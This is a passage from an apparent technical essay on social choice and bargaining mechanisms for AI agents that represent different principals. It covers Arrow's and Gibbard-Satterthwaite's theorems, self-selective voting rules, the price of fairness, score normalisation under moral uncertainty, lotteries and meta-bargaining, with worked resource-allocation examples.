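Awarding points for each place does not help. Each allocation is ranked first by one agent, second by another and third by another, so with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, every allocation scores 6. For the same reason, any rule that treats the agents alike and the allocations alike has to declare a tie.

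### Why no other rule escapes

Arrow's proof can be shown with two agents and three allocations, P, Q and R. Suppose agent 1 ranks P above Q, agent 2 ranks Q above P, and the group ranks P above Q. By independence, the group must rank P above Q whenever the agents rank P and Q this way, wherever they rank R.

Now let agent 1 rank them P, Q, R and agent 2 rank them Q, R, P. The group ranks P above Q, as just assumed, and Q above R because both agents do. To be consistent, it must also rank P above R, although agent 2 ranks R above P. By independence, the group must rank P above R whenever the two agents disagree this way about P and R. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that agent 1 decides every pair, which makes it a dictator.

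To avoid a dictator, the group must therefore be indifferent whenever the two agents disagree. The last step of the proof in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* rules this out too. Suppose agent 1 ranks three options P, Q, R from best to worst, and agent 2 ranks them R, P, Q. Both put P above Q, so the group does too. They disagree about R and each of the other two, so the group must be indifferent between R and P, and between R and Q. But then it would also have to be indifferent between P and Q, which contradicts its ranking of P above Q.

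The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that the theorem does not apply to moral criteria. She argued that a criterion such as "largest total" can rank X, Y and Z in only one way, whereas people can change their minds, so it makes no sense to demand a rule that works for every possible ranking. Her objection holds for a designer who knows which criteria the agents will bring. It is less helpful to a designer who must publish the mechanism before any agent arrives, because the next agent could bring almost any criterion. It also does not remove the cycle above, which needs only three fixed criteria and one set of payoffs.

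### What to give up

Relaxing the social ordering condition a little gains almost nothing, even though a mechanism only has to return one allocation, not a complete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Allan Gibbard for rules whose strict preferences are consistent but whose ties need not be. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, each member of some group of agents can veto any strict preference. If all the agents hold a veto, the rule can reject an allocation that everyone ranks below another, but it cannot settle any dispute between agents.

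The designer could also impose a single criterion and ignore what the agents think of it. This gives up weak Pareto, because every agent may rank some other allocation above the imposed one. The loss is easy to overlook because the imposed allocation may still be efficient in payoffs. Suppose one of the two agents sharing the accelerator is a utilitarian, the other favours the Nash solution, and the designer imposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky division of 37.5 hours for A. This division wastes no hours, but both agents would rank 50 hours for A higher by their own criteria.

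Weak Pareto is also a problem for agents that argue from entitlement, because Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that, with an unrestricted domain, it conflicts with giving each agent the final say over its own affairs. Suppose a software licence can go to A, to B or to nobody. A thinks the tool is wasteful and would prefer that nobody have it, but would rather use it sparingly itself than let B have it. B would most like A to have it, and would rather have it itself than see it go unused. If each agent may decide whether to accept a licence that would otherwise go unused, "nobody" ranks above "A", and "B" ranks above "nobody". Both agents prefer "A" to "B", so weak Pareto ranks "A" above "B", which completes a cycle. Both would gain from a contract under which A takes the licence, so the simplest remedy is to let agents trade away their rights.

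Restricting the domain, where possible, requires the smallest sacrifice. In the accelerator example, nobody has to give up anything because the required condition already holds. Every division lies on a line from 0 to 60 hours for A, and each of the four criteria has a single best point on that line, with divisions getting steadily worse on either side. Rankings with this shape are called *single-peaked*. When an odd number of agents have such rankings, majority voting never cycles, and the median agent's favourite wins.

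The single-peak condition fails for X, Y and Z. If three allocations lie on a line, an agent with a single peak never ranks the middle one last. But each of X, Y and Z is some agent's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle. Assuming that agents are selfish does not guarantee the condition either. Arrow imagines two people dividing ten units of each of two goods. The first person might get 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, with the rest going to the second person. Switching from one division to another gives each person more of one good and less of the other, so even perfectly selfish people could rank the three divisions in any order.

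When the allocations cannot be arranged along a line, independence is usually the least harmful condition to drop, and some fairness criteria are incompatible with it anyway. For example, comparing two allocations by envy-freeness requires knowing how the agents rank a third, in which their bundles are swapped.

Arrow gave an example of what can go wrong without independence. Two voters rank four candidates K, L, M, N, and a third ranks them M, N, K, L. If the four places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, K wins with 10 points and M gets 8. If L withdraws and the voters score the remaining three candidates with 3, 2 and 1 points, K and M tie at 7, even though every voter ranked L below K. An agent that favours K could therefore break the tie by proposing L. A designer can prevent this by fixing the list of allocations before the agents see one another's rankings, but agents will then compete over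 who writes the list.

Having agents grade allocations instead of only ranking them can also help. Suppose each agent grades every allocation as excellent, good, fair or poor, and the mechanism picks the one with the highest middle grade. The total-payoff agent grades X excellent, Y fair and Z poor; the worst-off agent grades Y excellent, Z fair and X poor; and the entitlement agent grades Z excellent, X good and Y poor. X wins because its middle grade is good, while the other two have a middle grade of fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for an odd number of agents, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades instead of rankings. Arrow accepted late in life that grading changes the problem.

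But grades have to mean the same thing to every agent. If the entitlement agent grades more strictly and calls X "fair", all three allocations tie, although no agent has changed its ranking. An impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies when agents' thresholds can differ widely. Companies that train their agents separately have no common standard for "good", so comparing grades raises much the same problem as setting an exchange rate between A's points and B's. An algorithm that maximises acceptance has a similar problem, because it relies on each agent's threshold for accepting an allocation.

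### Agents that can search for profitable lies

So far the agents have reported their rankings honestly. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no agent can ever gain by misreporting. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a strategy-proof mechanism must have a dictator if it picks a single allocation from the agents' rankings without using chance, at least three allocations can win, and the agents may hold any rankings.

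The vote on X, Y and Z is an example. If X faces Y first and the winner faces Z, honest voting produces Z, which the total-payoff agent ranks last. That agent can do better by voting for Y in the first round. Y then beats both X and Z, and the total payoff rises from 11 to 15. The agent lied to serve its principle and gained nothing privately. A designer therefore cannot expect agents to be honest just because they are sincere about fairness.

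Point-scoring rules are also vulnerable to voters who misreport their rankings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to last place, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of its list, B falls to 9 and A wins. Jean-Charles de Borda, after whom the method is named, reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was intended for honest people.

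Software makes such lies easier to find. Four options allow 24 strict rankings, and ten allow about 3.6 million. An agent that can predict the other reports can try every ranking on a copy of the mechanism and submit the one that gets it the best result. The theorem does not establish how often a profitable lie exists, and an agent that knows nothing about the others may do worse by guessing at a lie than by reporting truthfully. But agents that meet thousands of times will learn much about one another's rankings.

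A designer who drops independence of irrelevant alternatives to escape Arrow's theorem should expect agents to misreport their preferences strategically more often. The political scientist Iain McLean defends the condition mainly because it limits such manipulation.

If the agents have single-peaked rankings, the median rule is both strategy-proof and free of cycles, so restricting the domain is again the first option to consider. Reducing the list to two allocations also works, because under majority voting between two options no agent gains by voting for the one it likes less. But agents will then try to influence which two allocations reach the vote. In most other cases, dropping the ban on chance sacrifices the least. If a mechanism draws one agent at random and gives it its first choice, no agent can gain by lying.

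### Choosing the rule that chooses

Since no rule meets every condition, agents may also disagree about which rule to use. They could vote on it, but then they need a rule for that vote, and another to choose that rule. Buchanan and Tullock noticed this regress in *The Calculus of Consent*, though they mostly avoided it by focusing on unanimous consent. One way to stop it would be to find a rule that selects itself when agents use it to choose among rules.

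*Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) turned this idea into a test. Voters rank the available rules by the outcomes the rules would produce. A rule is *self-selective* if it picks itself when the voters apply it to those rankings. It is *universally* self-selective if it picks itself against every finite set of rival rules and for every set of rankings.

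When voters use plurality or Borda's scoring method to choose between the two, either rule can select the other. Plurality counts only first choices, while the Borda method awards points by rank. In an example from *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025), three voters rank four options x, y, z, w, and two rank them y, z, w, x. Plurality picks x, and the Borda method picks y by 17 points to 14. The three voters who prefer x therefore prefer plurality, and the other two prefer the Borda method. With only two options, both rules reduce to a majority vote, so the Borda method selects plurality over itself. In a second example, x has two first places and three other options have one each. Plurality picks x again, but three of the five voters prefer the Borda winner, so plurality selects the Borda method over itself.

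Koray proved that a *neutral* and *unanimous* rule is universally self-selective only if it is dictatorial. A neutral rule treats all options alike, and a unanimous rule picks any option everyone ranks first. Suppose such a rule picks P, and let Q be any losing option. Some rival rule picks Q. Agents who prefer P to Q will favour the original rule and the rest will favour the rival, so the vote between the two rules is a vote between P and Q. A rule that always picks itself must therefore pick P when P and Q are the only options. This holds for every losing option, so removing losing options never changes the winner, and an argument like Arrow's then shows that the rule is dictatorial. Koray also proved that, for neutral and unanimous rules, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to strategy-proofness combined with independence.

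If the three agents in the earlier cycle vote on which criterion to adopt, their votes will cycle just as their votes on allocations did, because "largest total" leads to X, "best for the worst-off" to Y and "recipient 1's payoff" to Z. Each criterion ranks first when judged by its own standard. For example, an agent that judges criteria by the total they produce will pick "largest total". But adopting that criterion gives the total-payoff agent its first choice every time, which is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense.

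Koray's test assumes that agents care only about what a rule will choose. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) cites work by Nicolas Houy in which voters judge rules on their own merits and may object to a dictatorship even if it benefits them. An agent with a principle about procedures, such as equal votes for all, would judge rules this way. We can infer little about a group of such agents from Koray's result, because their rankings of allocations do not determine their rankings of rules.

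### Rules that survive fewer challenges

A self-selective rule that must choose itself over every possible rival faces some absurd rivals, so an obvious way to relax the requirement is to allow fewer of them. Koray and Slinko let the group exclude inefficient rules in advance. With at least three voters, this adds only one new kind of efficient self-selective rule, which always picks the efficient allocation that one particular voter likes least. They note that this kind of rule takes account of everyone's rankings and gives nobody an unfair advantage.

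This would be a strange rule to impose on a principal's agent, and it would give the agent a reason to lie. If the total-payoff agent had this role in the example, it would get Z, but it could get Y instead by reporting Y as its last choice.

Under one weaker form of stability, a family of rules passes if its members always choose a rule from that family, but this still yields dictatorships and their opposites. Loosening the requirement further admits many point-scoring rules.

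*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that a neutral rule that survives every one-to-one contest with another rule also survives against any larger set of rivals. Comparing rules two at a time therefore lets no additional neutral rules pass, and when voters may hold any rankings, only dictatorships do. Real reforms usually compare rules this way, setting the existing rule against one challenger, as Britain did in 2011, when 67.9% of voters chose to keep first-past-the-post.

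The same paper has a positive result for restricted preferences. If there is always an option that beats each of the others by a strict majority, then choosing that option is the only rule that is unanimous, neutral and self-selective and treats all voters alike. If a utilitarian, a Nash and an equal-gains agent vote on the accelerator, 50 hours for A beats both 60 and 25 by two votes to one, and the three agents would also vote to keep using majority rule. X, Y and Z have no such winner, so the result does not cover them.

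Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, weaken the test differently, by giving the existing rule an advantage. In their model, a group repeatedly decides between the status quo and a change, and a rule is a quota, the number of votes a change needs to pass. Each voter has a known probability of favouring change and wants the quota that will most often give it the result it prefers. A quota *q* is *self-stable* if no other quota could win the *q* votes needed to replace it.

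If the number of voters is odd and all are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is the only self-stable quota. This is true even if everyone is very conservative, because each voter is still more likely to be in the larger group than the smaller.

With more varied voters, there may be no self-stable quota. In one example, three voters each favour change with probability 1/2, a fourth with probability 3/8 and a fifth with probability 3/16. The first three prefer a quota of 2, the fourth a quota of 3 and the fifth a quota of 4. At a quota of 2, the fourth and fifth voters have enough votes to raise it to 3. At 3, the first three can lower it back to 2. At 4, the first four can lower it to 3. Everyone wants to raise a quota of 1 and lower a quota of 5, so none of the five quotas is self-stable.

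Barbera and Jackson offer two remedies. One is to forbid quotas below a majority. In the example, this makes a quota of 3 stable, because only the fifth voter wants to raise it. The other is to use a separate rule for amendments. Using simple majority for ordinary decisions and requiring unanimity to change that rule is self-stable for every group in their model. California had done the reverse, requiring two-thirds of the vote to pass school bond measures but only a simple majority to change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55% with only 53.4% in favour.

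The model covers choices between two options, so it does not show how to pick among X, Y and Z. It does suggest a simple way to handle the regress: a designer can drop the requirement that the rule survive every rival, and publish the rule with a stricter procedure for changing it that also governs changes to the procedure itself. The drawback is that an agent that does well under the original rule can block any change, which is an old objection to unanimity.

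### Fairness criteria for indivisible goods

Voting theorems don't address what the allocations contain. When goods are indivisible, some guarantees are impossible however the agents vote. If two agents want the only server, giving it to one makes the other envious, makes their payoffs unequal, and leaves the other with less than half of its value for everything on offer. Envy-freeness up to one good is always possible, but guaranteeing it can reduce total value.

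Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, measure this loss by dividing the largest possible total value by the largest total that a fair allocation can reach. The *price* of a fairness guarantee is the largest this ratio can be in any problem. They first scale each agent's values so that the full set of goods is worth the same to every agent. The figures therefore depend on comparing value between agents, which some principals will reject.

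A small example, adapted from theirs, shows where the loss comes from. Agent 1 values three servers at 32, 34 and 34 points, and agent 2 values them at 0, 50 and 50. The largest total is 132, with the first server going to agent 1 and the others to agent 2. But agent 1 then has 32 points and would still envy agent 2 if one of agent 2's servers were removed, because it values the remaining one at 34. To satisfy the guarantee, each agent must get one of the last two servers. The best such allocation also gives agent 1 the first server, so agent 1 gets 66 points and agent 2 gets 50, for a total of 116. The guarantee lowers the total by about 12% here, and for two agents it can never lower it by more than about 13.4%.

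Other guarantees have a higher price. The table gives the price for two agents, along with the ratio for the worst allocation that still satisfies each guarantee. In round-robin, the agents take turns choosing their favourite remaining good.

| Guarantee, two agents | Price | Ratio for the worst qualifying allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free up to one good | 1.143 to 1.155 | no limit |
| Envy-free up to any good | 1.5 | no limit |
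| Largest product of payoffs | 1.174 to 1.25 | 1.174 to 1.25 |
| Highest payoff for the worse-off agent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Round-robin | 2 | 4 |

Where the table gives a range, the exact figure lies within it. The last column matters to a designer who promises only a fair result. An allocation can be envy-free up to one good and still waste nearly all the value, for instance by giving each agent the goods that only the other one wants. Maximising the product of payoffs avoids this. Bei and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting allocation is always Pareto-efficient and envy-free up to one good. For two agents, giving up exact envy-freeness and using this rule is therefore a small sacrifice, although the total payoff may be up to a fifth below the maximum that a utilitarian agent wants.

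The compromise loses more total value as the number of agents grows. In an example with 100 agents and 100 goods, ten specialists each value a different set of ten goods at 0.1 per good, and the other 90 agents value every good at 0.01. Giving the specialists the goods they want yields a total value of 10. But if any of the other 90 agents got nothing, someone would hold at least two goods, and the agent with nothing would envy that holder even if one were removed, which the compromise does not allow. All 90 must therefore receive something, which reduces the total to at most 1.9.

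In general, the price of envy-freeness up to one good grows in proportion to the square root of the number of agents, while the price of maximizing the product of payoffs grows in proportion to the number of agents. Taking turns with a server over many rounds can remove envy, but the server then behaves like a divisible good, and for divisible goods the price of exact envy-freeness also grows with the square root of the number of agents.

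## Choosing among criteria by vote, weights or lottery

A designer who has decided which guarantees to give up still needs a procedure that turns several criteria into one allocation. Suppose three agents must decide how A and B share the 100 hours. A utilitarian agent would give A 60 hours, an agent that applies the Nash solution would give A 50, and an equal-gains agent would give A 25. The three agents can vote, add up their scores, draw lots, or look for a decision that each will accept for its own reasons.

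### The median

In the simplest vote, each agent names a number of hours and the mechanism returns the middle one, here 50. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this median beats every alternative in a majority vote when preferences are single-peaked, as they are here. The Nash and equal-gains agents prefer 50 to any higher number, and the Nash and utilitarian agents prefer it to any lower one.

No agent gains by lying when the middle number is chosen. The equal-gains agent would like A to have fewer than 50 hours, but if it reports 0 instead of 25, the middle number is still 50. If it reports 55, the result rises to 55, which it likes even less. Taking the mean would reward exaggeration, because the equal-gains agent could lower the result from 45 hours to 36.7 by reporting 0.

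The median also works well when the units are disputed. Changing the exchange rate between A's points and B's moves the utilitarian's and the equal-gains agent's favourites in opposite directions. Whenever one is above 50, the other is below it, so the median stays at 50.

This requires an agent in the middle. If only the utilitarian and the equal-gains agent vote, every division from 25 to 60 hours is equally central. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that a designer can add fixed votes in advance, one fewer than the number of agents, and keep the rule strategy-proof and Pareto-efficient. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, presents such rules as a way around the impossibility theorems. With two agents, a single fixed vote at 40 gives A 40 hours whenever the agents' favourites lie on opposite sides of 40. The agents have to agree on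 the fixed vote beforehand because it determines the division in those cases.

The median does not depend on how much an agent cares. If two of the three agents share a criterion, that criterion is chosen every time, and the third agent has no influence even over thousands of rounds.

With several goods, the method has a deeper problem, because an agent may be unable to name its favourite split of one good without knowing the result for another. On the second accelerator described earlier, B earns 3 points an hour for up to 60 hours and A earns 1. The equal-gains agent favours giving A 75 hours on this machine if A gets 25 on the first, but only 40 if A gets 60 on the first.

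When this problem does not arise, preferences are called *separable*, and voting on each item separately is strategy-proof. But *Aggregation* notes that the result is generally not Pareto-efficient. Suppose three agents vote on three upgrades to a shared cluster. Each upgrade takes 1 point from every agent and gives 4 points to one agent, a different one each time. Every upgrade loses two votes to one, although adopting all three would leave each agent 1 point better off. Voting on whole packages would avoid this loss, but packages do not lie along a line, so majority cycles can return.

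### Averaging the scores

Adding up welfare functions gives every agent some influence, but the result depends on how each function is scaled. If A gets *h* hours, with *h* between 25 and 60, the total payoff is 100 + 2*h* and the worse-off agent's payoff is 100 − *h*. Their sum rises with *h*, so adding the raw scores gives A 60 hours. When the number of agents is fixed, a utilitarian could just as well report the average payoff, which is 50 + *h*. Every division in this range would then tie.

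The usual remedy is to rescale each criterion so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The result then depends on which options the mechanism uses to set the scale.

| Options that set the scale | Average score at 25 hours | Average score at 60 hours | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 hours | 0.71 | 0.77 | 60 hours |
| 25 to 60 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 | every division ties |
| 0 to 60 hours, or an idle machine | 0.84 | 0.77 | 25 hours |

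In the first row, 60 hours scores 1 on the total and 40/75 on the worse-off agent's payoff, while 25 hours scores 25/60 and 1. In the second row, each extra hour adds 1/35 to one score and takes 1/35 from the other. In the third row, the idle machine extends the total's scale down to 0, so the difference between 150 and 220 points matters less. Neither agent wants the machine to be idle or A to get fewer than 25 hours, but those options determine which agent wins.

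Averaging these two criteria's scores also doesn't tend to produce a compromise, because both scores change at a constant rate between 25 and 60 hours. Including the Nash agent's curved score in the average gives 54.2 hours on the first scale and 50 on the second.

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how someone unsure which moral theory is right should act. A common proposal is to multiply each theory's score for an action by the person's confidence in the theory, and choose the action with the highest sum. This requires a common scale, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare several ways to build one in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. One is *range normalisation*, the method used above. Another, *variance normalisation*, gives every criterion's scores the same variance, a measure of how far they typically lie from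 their mean.

Range and variance normalisation can select different divisions. Suppose three utilitarians and two entitlement agents vote on the accelerator. B's principal paid for 70 hours, so the entitlement agents give the top score to any division that leaves B at least 70 hours and zero to the rest. The choice is between 30 and 60 hours for A. Under range normalisation over 0 to 60 hours, 30 hours scores 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5 and 60 hours scores 3, so A gets 30. Under variance normalisation, with all divisions from 0 to 60 hours counting equally, the two options differ by about 1.73 standard deviations for each utilitarian and 2 for each entitlement agent. The utilitarians' total of 5.2 in favour of 60 hours exceeds the entitlement agents' total of 4 in favour of 30, so A gets 60.

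Range normalisation therefore favours criteria that sort everything into good and bad. In an extreme case from Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she must tell the truth.

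The article's main argument for equalising variance is that it gives criteria equal say. A criterion that scores all options alike has no influence on a decision, so the article measures influence by how far a criterion's scores lie from the nearest set of identical scores. Equal influence then means equal variance if distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, but equal range if distance is the largest difference on any single option. A second argument is based on equalising how much each criterion would gain, by its own standard, from a little extra weight. This also leads to variance, given some assumptions about how little anyone knows of the other criteria. The case for variance is reasonable but not decisive, since the choice of distance is partly a matter of mathematical taste, as the article acknowledges.

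Under variance normalisation, the result still depends on which options are listed. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained software agents in small simulated worlds where a runaway trolley threatens several people and the agent can divert it towards one. The agents weighed two moral theories, one counting everyone harmed and the other counting only harm that the agent caused. Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" button, which scored −300 on the first theory and −10 on the second. Pressing it was never the best option under either theory. But the button widened the spread of the first theory's scores more, so normalisation gave that theory less weight, and the agent let the trolley run on in many cases where it had previously diverted it. They ran each variant only once, but the effect follows from the arithmetic, as it does with the idle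 machine.

Deleting options that every criterion ranks below some other option would remove the button. On the accelerator, however, it would leave only the divisions from 25 to 60 hours, which all tie. A designer can instead fix one scale in advance for all the decisions the agents are likely to face. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer this because rescaling for each decision separately can produce cycles. With only two options, every method that rescales this way reduces to a weighted majority vote. A fixed scale also lets an agent treat some decisions as more important than others. The agents must then agree on how likely each kind of decision is, which may be easier than agreeing on fairness but would still require negotiation.

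Averaging also rewards lying. On the scale from 0 to 60 hours, the equal-gains agent loses if it is honest, but if it claims that 60 hours is as bad as 0, the average at 60 falls to 0.5 and A gets 25 hours. The utilitarian can then force a tie by claiming that 25 hours is worthless. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states more generally that no way of setting the scale is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and avoids a dictator. Computing scores from published formulas instead of accepting the agents' own numbers prevents this particular lie, but an agent can still misreport its payoffs or its criterion.

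If scores are not rescaled, one agent with huge scores can decide the outcome alone. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) calls this *fanaticism* and proposes choosing the option with the highest median score, or the highest mean after discarding the most extreme scores. Both methods help only when there are at least three agents. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that, for one class of methods, letting the weights on moral theories change with context violates weak Pareto, so an option need not lose to one that every theory ranks higher.

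Ecoffet and Lehman also tested a method in which each theory could vary the strength of its votes. Each had an equal budget of votes for or against actions, and the program multiplied its votes by its weight. The doomsday button had no effect on this method. But in a single decision, each theory put its whole budget on the action it ranked highest, so the theory with the larger weight determined the outcome, even where variance normalisation found a compromise. When the budget had to cover two decisions, the theories saved votes for the more important one, which is encouraging for agents that meet often.

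Principals can gain votes by copying their agents if the weights apply to budgets instead of votes and casting *v* votes uses *v*² of the budget. With a total budget of 1, a side with 0.4 casts 0.63 votes and loses to a side with 0.6, which casts 0.77. If the smaller side splits its budget equally between two agents, they cast 0.89 votes in total and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by applying the weights to votes.

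### Drawing a criterion by lot

Drawing one agent at random and carrying out its first choice gives agents no reason to misreport their preferences, and it doesn't require a common scale for comparing those preferences. Each of the three agents has an equal chance of being drawn, and A gets 45 hours on average.

A lottery's drawback is that it ignores compromises. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, three options score 0, 99 and 100 under one theory and 100, 99 and 0 under another. A draw between the theories' top options gives an average score of 50 under each theory, while the middle option would score 99 under both. Whichever option wins is efficient after the draw, but before it, both sides would have preferred the middle option.

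The loss is smaller on the accelerator. Giving A 45 hours for certain would match the lottery's average total of 190 points and its average of 55 for the worse-off agent. The Nash agent, however, scores 45 hours at 7,425, while its scores for the three possible draws average only 6,775. (This loss disappears if it multiplies the two principals' average payoffs instead of averaging the products.)

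Agents can recover much of the loss by bargaining before the draw. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it. They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. If the delegates all prefer a sure compromise to the gamble, they can all vote for the compromise. But once they negotiate, they have a reason to exaggerate how much they like the gamble, so the guarantee of honesty no longer holds.

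Repeating the draw reduces the uncertainty. Over 10,000 draws, A's average will almost always fall within half an hour of 45 hours. But repetition also makes it nearly certain that rare choices will occur. If an agent with a 0.1% chance of selection wants to do something disastrous, 10,000 draws will select it about ten times. Drawing once and keeping the result would help, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this is practical, because many teams would each make their own draw and draw again whenever they revised the weights. A designer should therefore exclude unacceptable allocations before any draw.

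When the goods are divisible, agents can split control of them instead of holding a lottery for it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss this approach for charitable giving in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Philanthropists already use something like it to distribute billions of dollars. In the accelerator example, each agent would control a third of the hours. If each applied its criterion only to its own third, A would receive 33.3 hours from the utilitarian, 16.7 from the Nash agent and 8.3 from the equal-gains agent, for a total of 58.3.

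That total is far above what two of the three agents want, and they would adjust if they anticipated it. The equal-gains agent would give A nothing, the utilitarian would still give A everything it could, and the Nash agent would add just enough to bring A's total to 50. Splitting control then leads to the same division as the median.

### Decisions that agents accept for different reasons

All these procedures assume that agents care only about the allocation. *Social Mechanism Design* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) also allows for agents that care how the group reached it. In its model, a decision consists of the agents' reports, the rule and the outcome, and each agent accepts or rejects it. *Consequentialists* judge only the outcome and *proceduralists* only the rule. *Disjunctivists* accept a decision if they approve of either.

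They illustrate this with three friends choosing a restaurant. Two prefer one place, and the third mildly prefers another but considers majority rule a fair way to decide. All three can therefore accept a majority vote for the first restaurant, two because they prefer it and the third because of how it was chosen.

The same can happen with the accelerator. Suppose the utilitarian will accept 60 hours for A, or any result of the median rule. The Nash agent will accept only 50 hours, and the equal-gains agent will accept any division that leaves B at least 50 points. For each outcome, Abramowitz and Mattei's algorithm counts the agents that accept the outcome itself. Among the rules that would produce that outcome from the current reports, it then finds the one that the largest number of the remaining agents accept. Finally, it selects the outcome and rule with the most acceptances in total.

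| Hours to A | Accept the outcome | Best rule that produces it | Accept because of the rule | Acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | utilitarian | largest total | none | 1 |
| 50 | Nash, equal-gains | median | utilitarian | 3 |
| 25 | equal-gains | equal gains | none | 1 |

If the mechanism had reached the same 50 hours by maximising the product of gains, the utilitarian would have rejected the division. A less strict, *implementation-indifferent* agent accepts any outcome that a rule it approves of would have produced, whatever rule the group used. For such agents, a second algorithm lists the outcomes each would accept and chooses the one on the most lists.

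*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among language-model agents, includes a simple vote of this type. Each player proposes a contract that attaches payments to actions, and all players approve or reject each proposal. The contract with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random, but it takes effect only if every player accepts it.

A vote may not produce a decision that every agent accepts. In a yes-or-no vote among consequentialists who each accept only the option they voted for, at least half will accept the majority's choice, but possibly no more. Proceduralists can be much harder to satisfy. If 100 agents each insist on one of the 50 possible majority thresholds, the best rule may satisfy only two of them. But if everyone on the losing side accepts majority rule, the decision satisfies everyone, even if the winners care only about the outcome.

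Abramowitz and Mattei also show how agents can amend a voting threshold in a way everyone accepts. Suppose ten agents start with a rule that a proposal needs more than five votes. Two agents prefer "more than five", one "more than six", four "more than seven" and three "more than nine". They vote on raising the threshold by one vote at a time, using the current rule to decide each increase. The first increase passes with eight votes and the second with seven. The third gets only three and fails, so the threshold stays at "more than seven".

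At each step, the losing agents would have lost under their own preferred threshold too. For example, the two agents that opposed the first increase believe more than five votes should be enough, and the proposal got eight. This works because the agents have single-peaked preferences over thresholds and are implementation-indifferent. An agent that insisted on using its own threshold would still object.

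The model does not cover what happens when an agent rejects the decision. It also treats all acceptable decisions as equally good, so agents in it have no reason to lie about what they accept. Without this assumption, an agent that will tolerate 50 hours but prefers 60 might do better by claiming that only 60 is acceptable.

A mechanism that chooses a different rule each time can also mislead agents about what it is doing. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) describe a problem that applies to a scheduler with light and heavy days. One agent cares only about results and wants A to go first on light days and B on heavy days. Another insists on a rule that always puts A first, and a third on a rule that always puts B first. If the mechanism picks the most acceptable rule each day, it can report "A always goes first" on light days and "B always goes first" on heavy days. Each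 day, it appears to satisfy the first agent and one of the other two.

Neither report is true, because the scheduler's real rule depends on the load. Only the first agent accepts that rule. Always putting A first would satisfy two agents on light days and one on heavy days. The same deception can occur when a mechanism gives each agent its own explanation of a decision. This doesn't harm an agent that judges only results, but it matters to one that cares what would have happened with different reports. Publishing the mechanism's code lets agents check the real rule before they accept it.

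### Taking the median first and bargaining afterwards

A designer can combine these procedures. *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) does so for stakeholders who must agree on how to make an AI system fair. Its *Fairness Debt Contract* contains three numbers: a threshold for how unequal the system's results may be, a weight on harms, and a budget for how much accuracy the stakeholders will give up. In the proposed *Median-then-Nash* protocol, the stakeholders first use medians to narrow the range of contracts and then apply Nash bargaining.

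The study compared four protocols in a simulation with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds. Median-then-Nash reached agreement in every round, while requiring unanimity never produced agreement. Median-then-Nash had a welfare score of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

"Welfare" here means the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction with the contract, a utilitarian measure. The Nash solution maximizes a product rather than a sum, so it need not do well on this measure. The 1.6-fold gain therefore supports the combined protocol only if the stakeholders already accept the sum as the right test.

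Anyone with the stakeholders' numbers can check the median stage. But the contract has three numbers, and taking the median of each separately may miss a package that everyone prefers, as with the cluster upgrades. The Nash stage can search for such packages within the range the medians leave open. However, it depends on how satisfied each stakeholder claims to be, so stakeholders again have a reason to exaggerate.

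The score does not measure how the resulting AI system treats the people it makes decisions about. A contract could satisfy all 20 stakeholders and still leave those people worse off if none of the stakeholders represented them.

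## Reconciling two criteria by stepwise concession

Voting suits three or more agents. Two agents with different criteria tie unless the designer adds a fixed vote, which then decides the outcome. Since the 1980s, economists have studied an alternative for two parties called *meta-bargaining*, in which each party proposes a bargaining solution and a mechanism reconciles the proposals.

Each agent must propose a rule, such as "largest product of gains", not just a number of hours. When the two rules disagree, most of these mechanisms change the bargaining problem slightly and apply both rules again until the results match. People would find that tedious, but a software agent can submit its rule as a short program. The mechanisms differ in what they change between rounds, and this largely determines which criterion prevails.

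### Striking out payoffs above the claims

The earliest mechanism comes from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986). Each agent names a solution and claims the payoff it would get under that solution. If the two claims are too large to satisfy together, the mechanism removes every allocation that gives an agent more than it claimed. It then applies both solutions to the remaining allocations.

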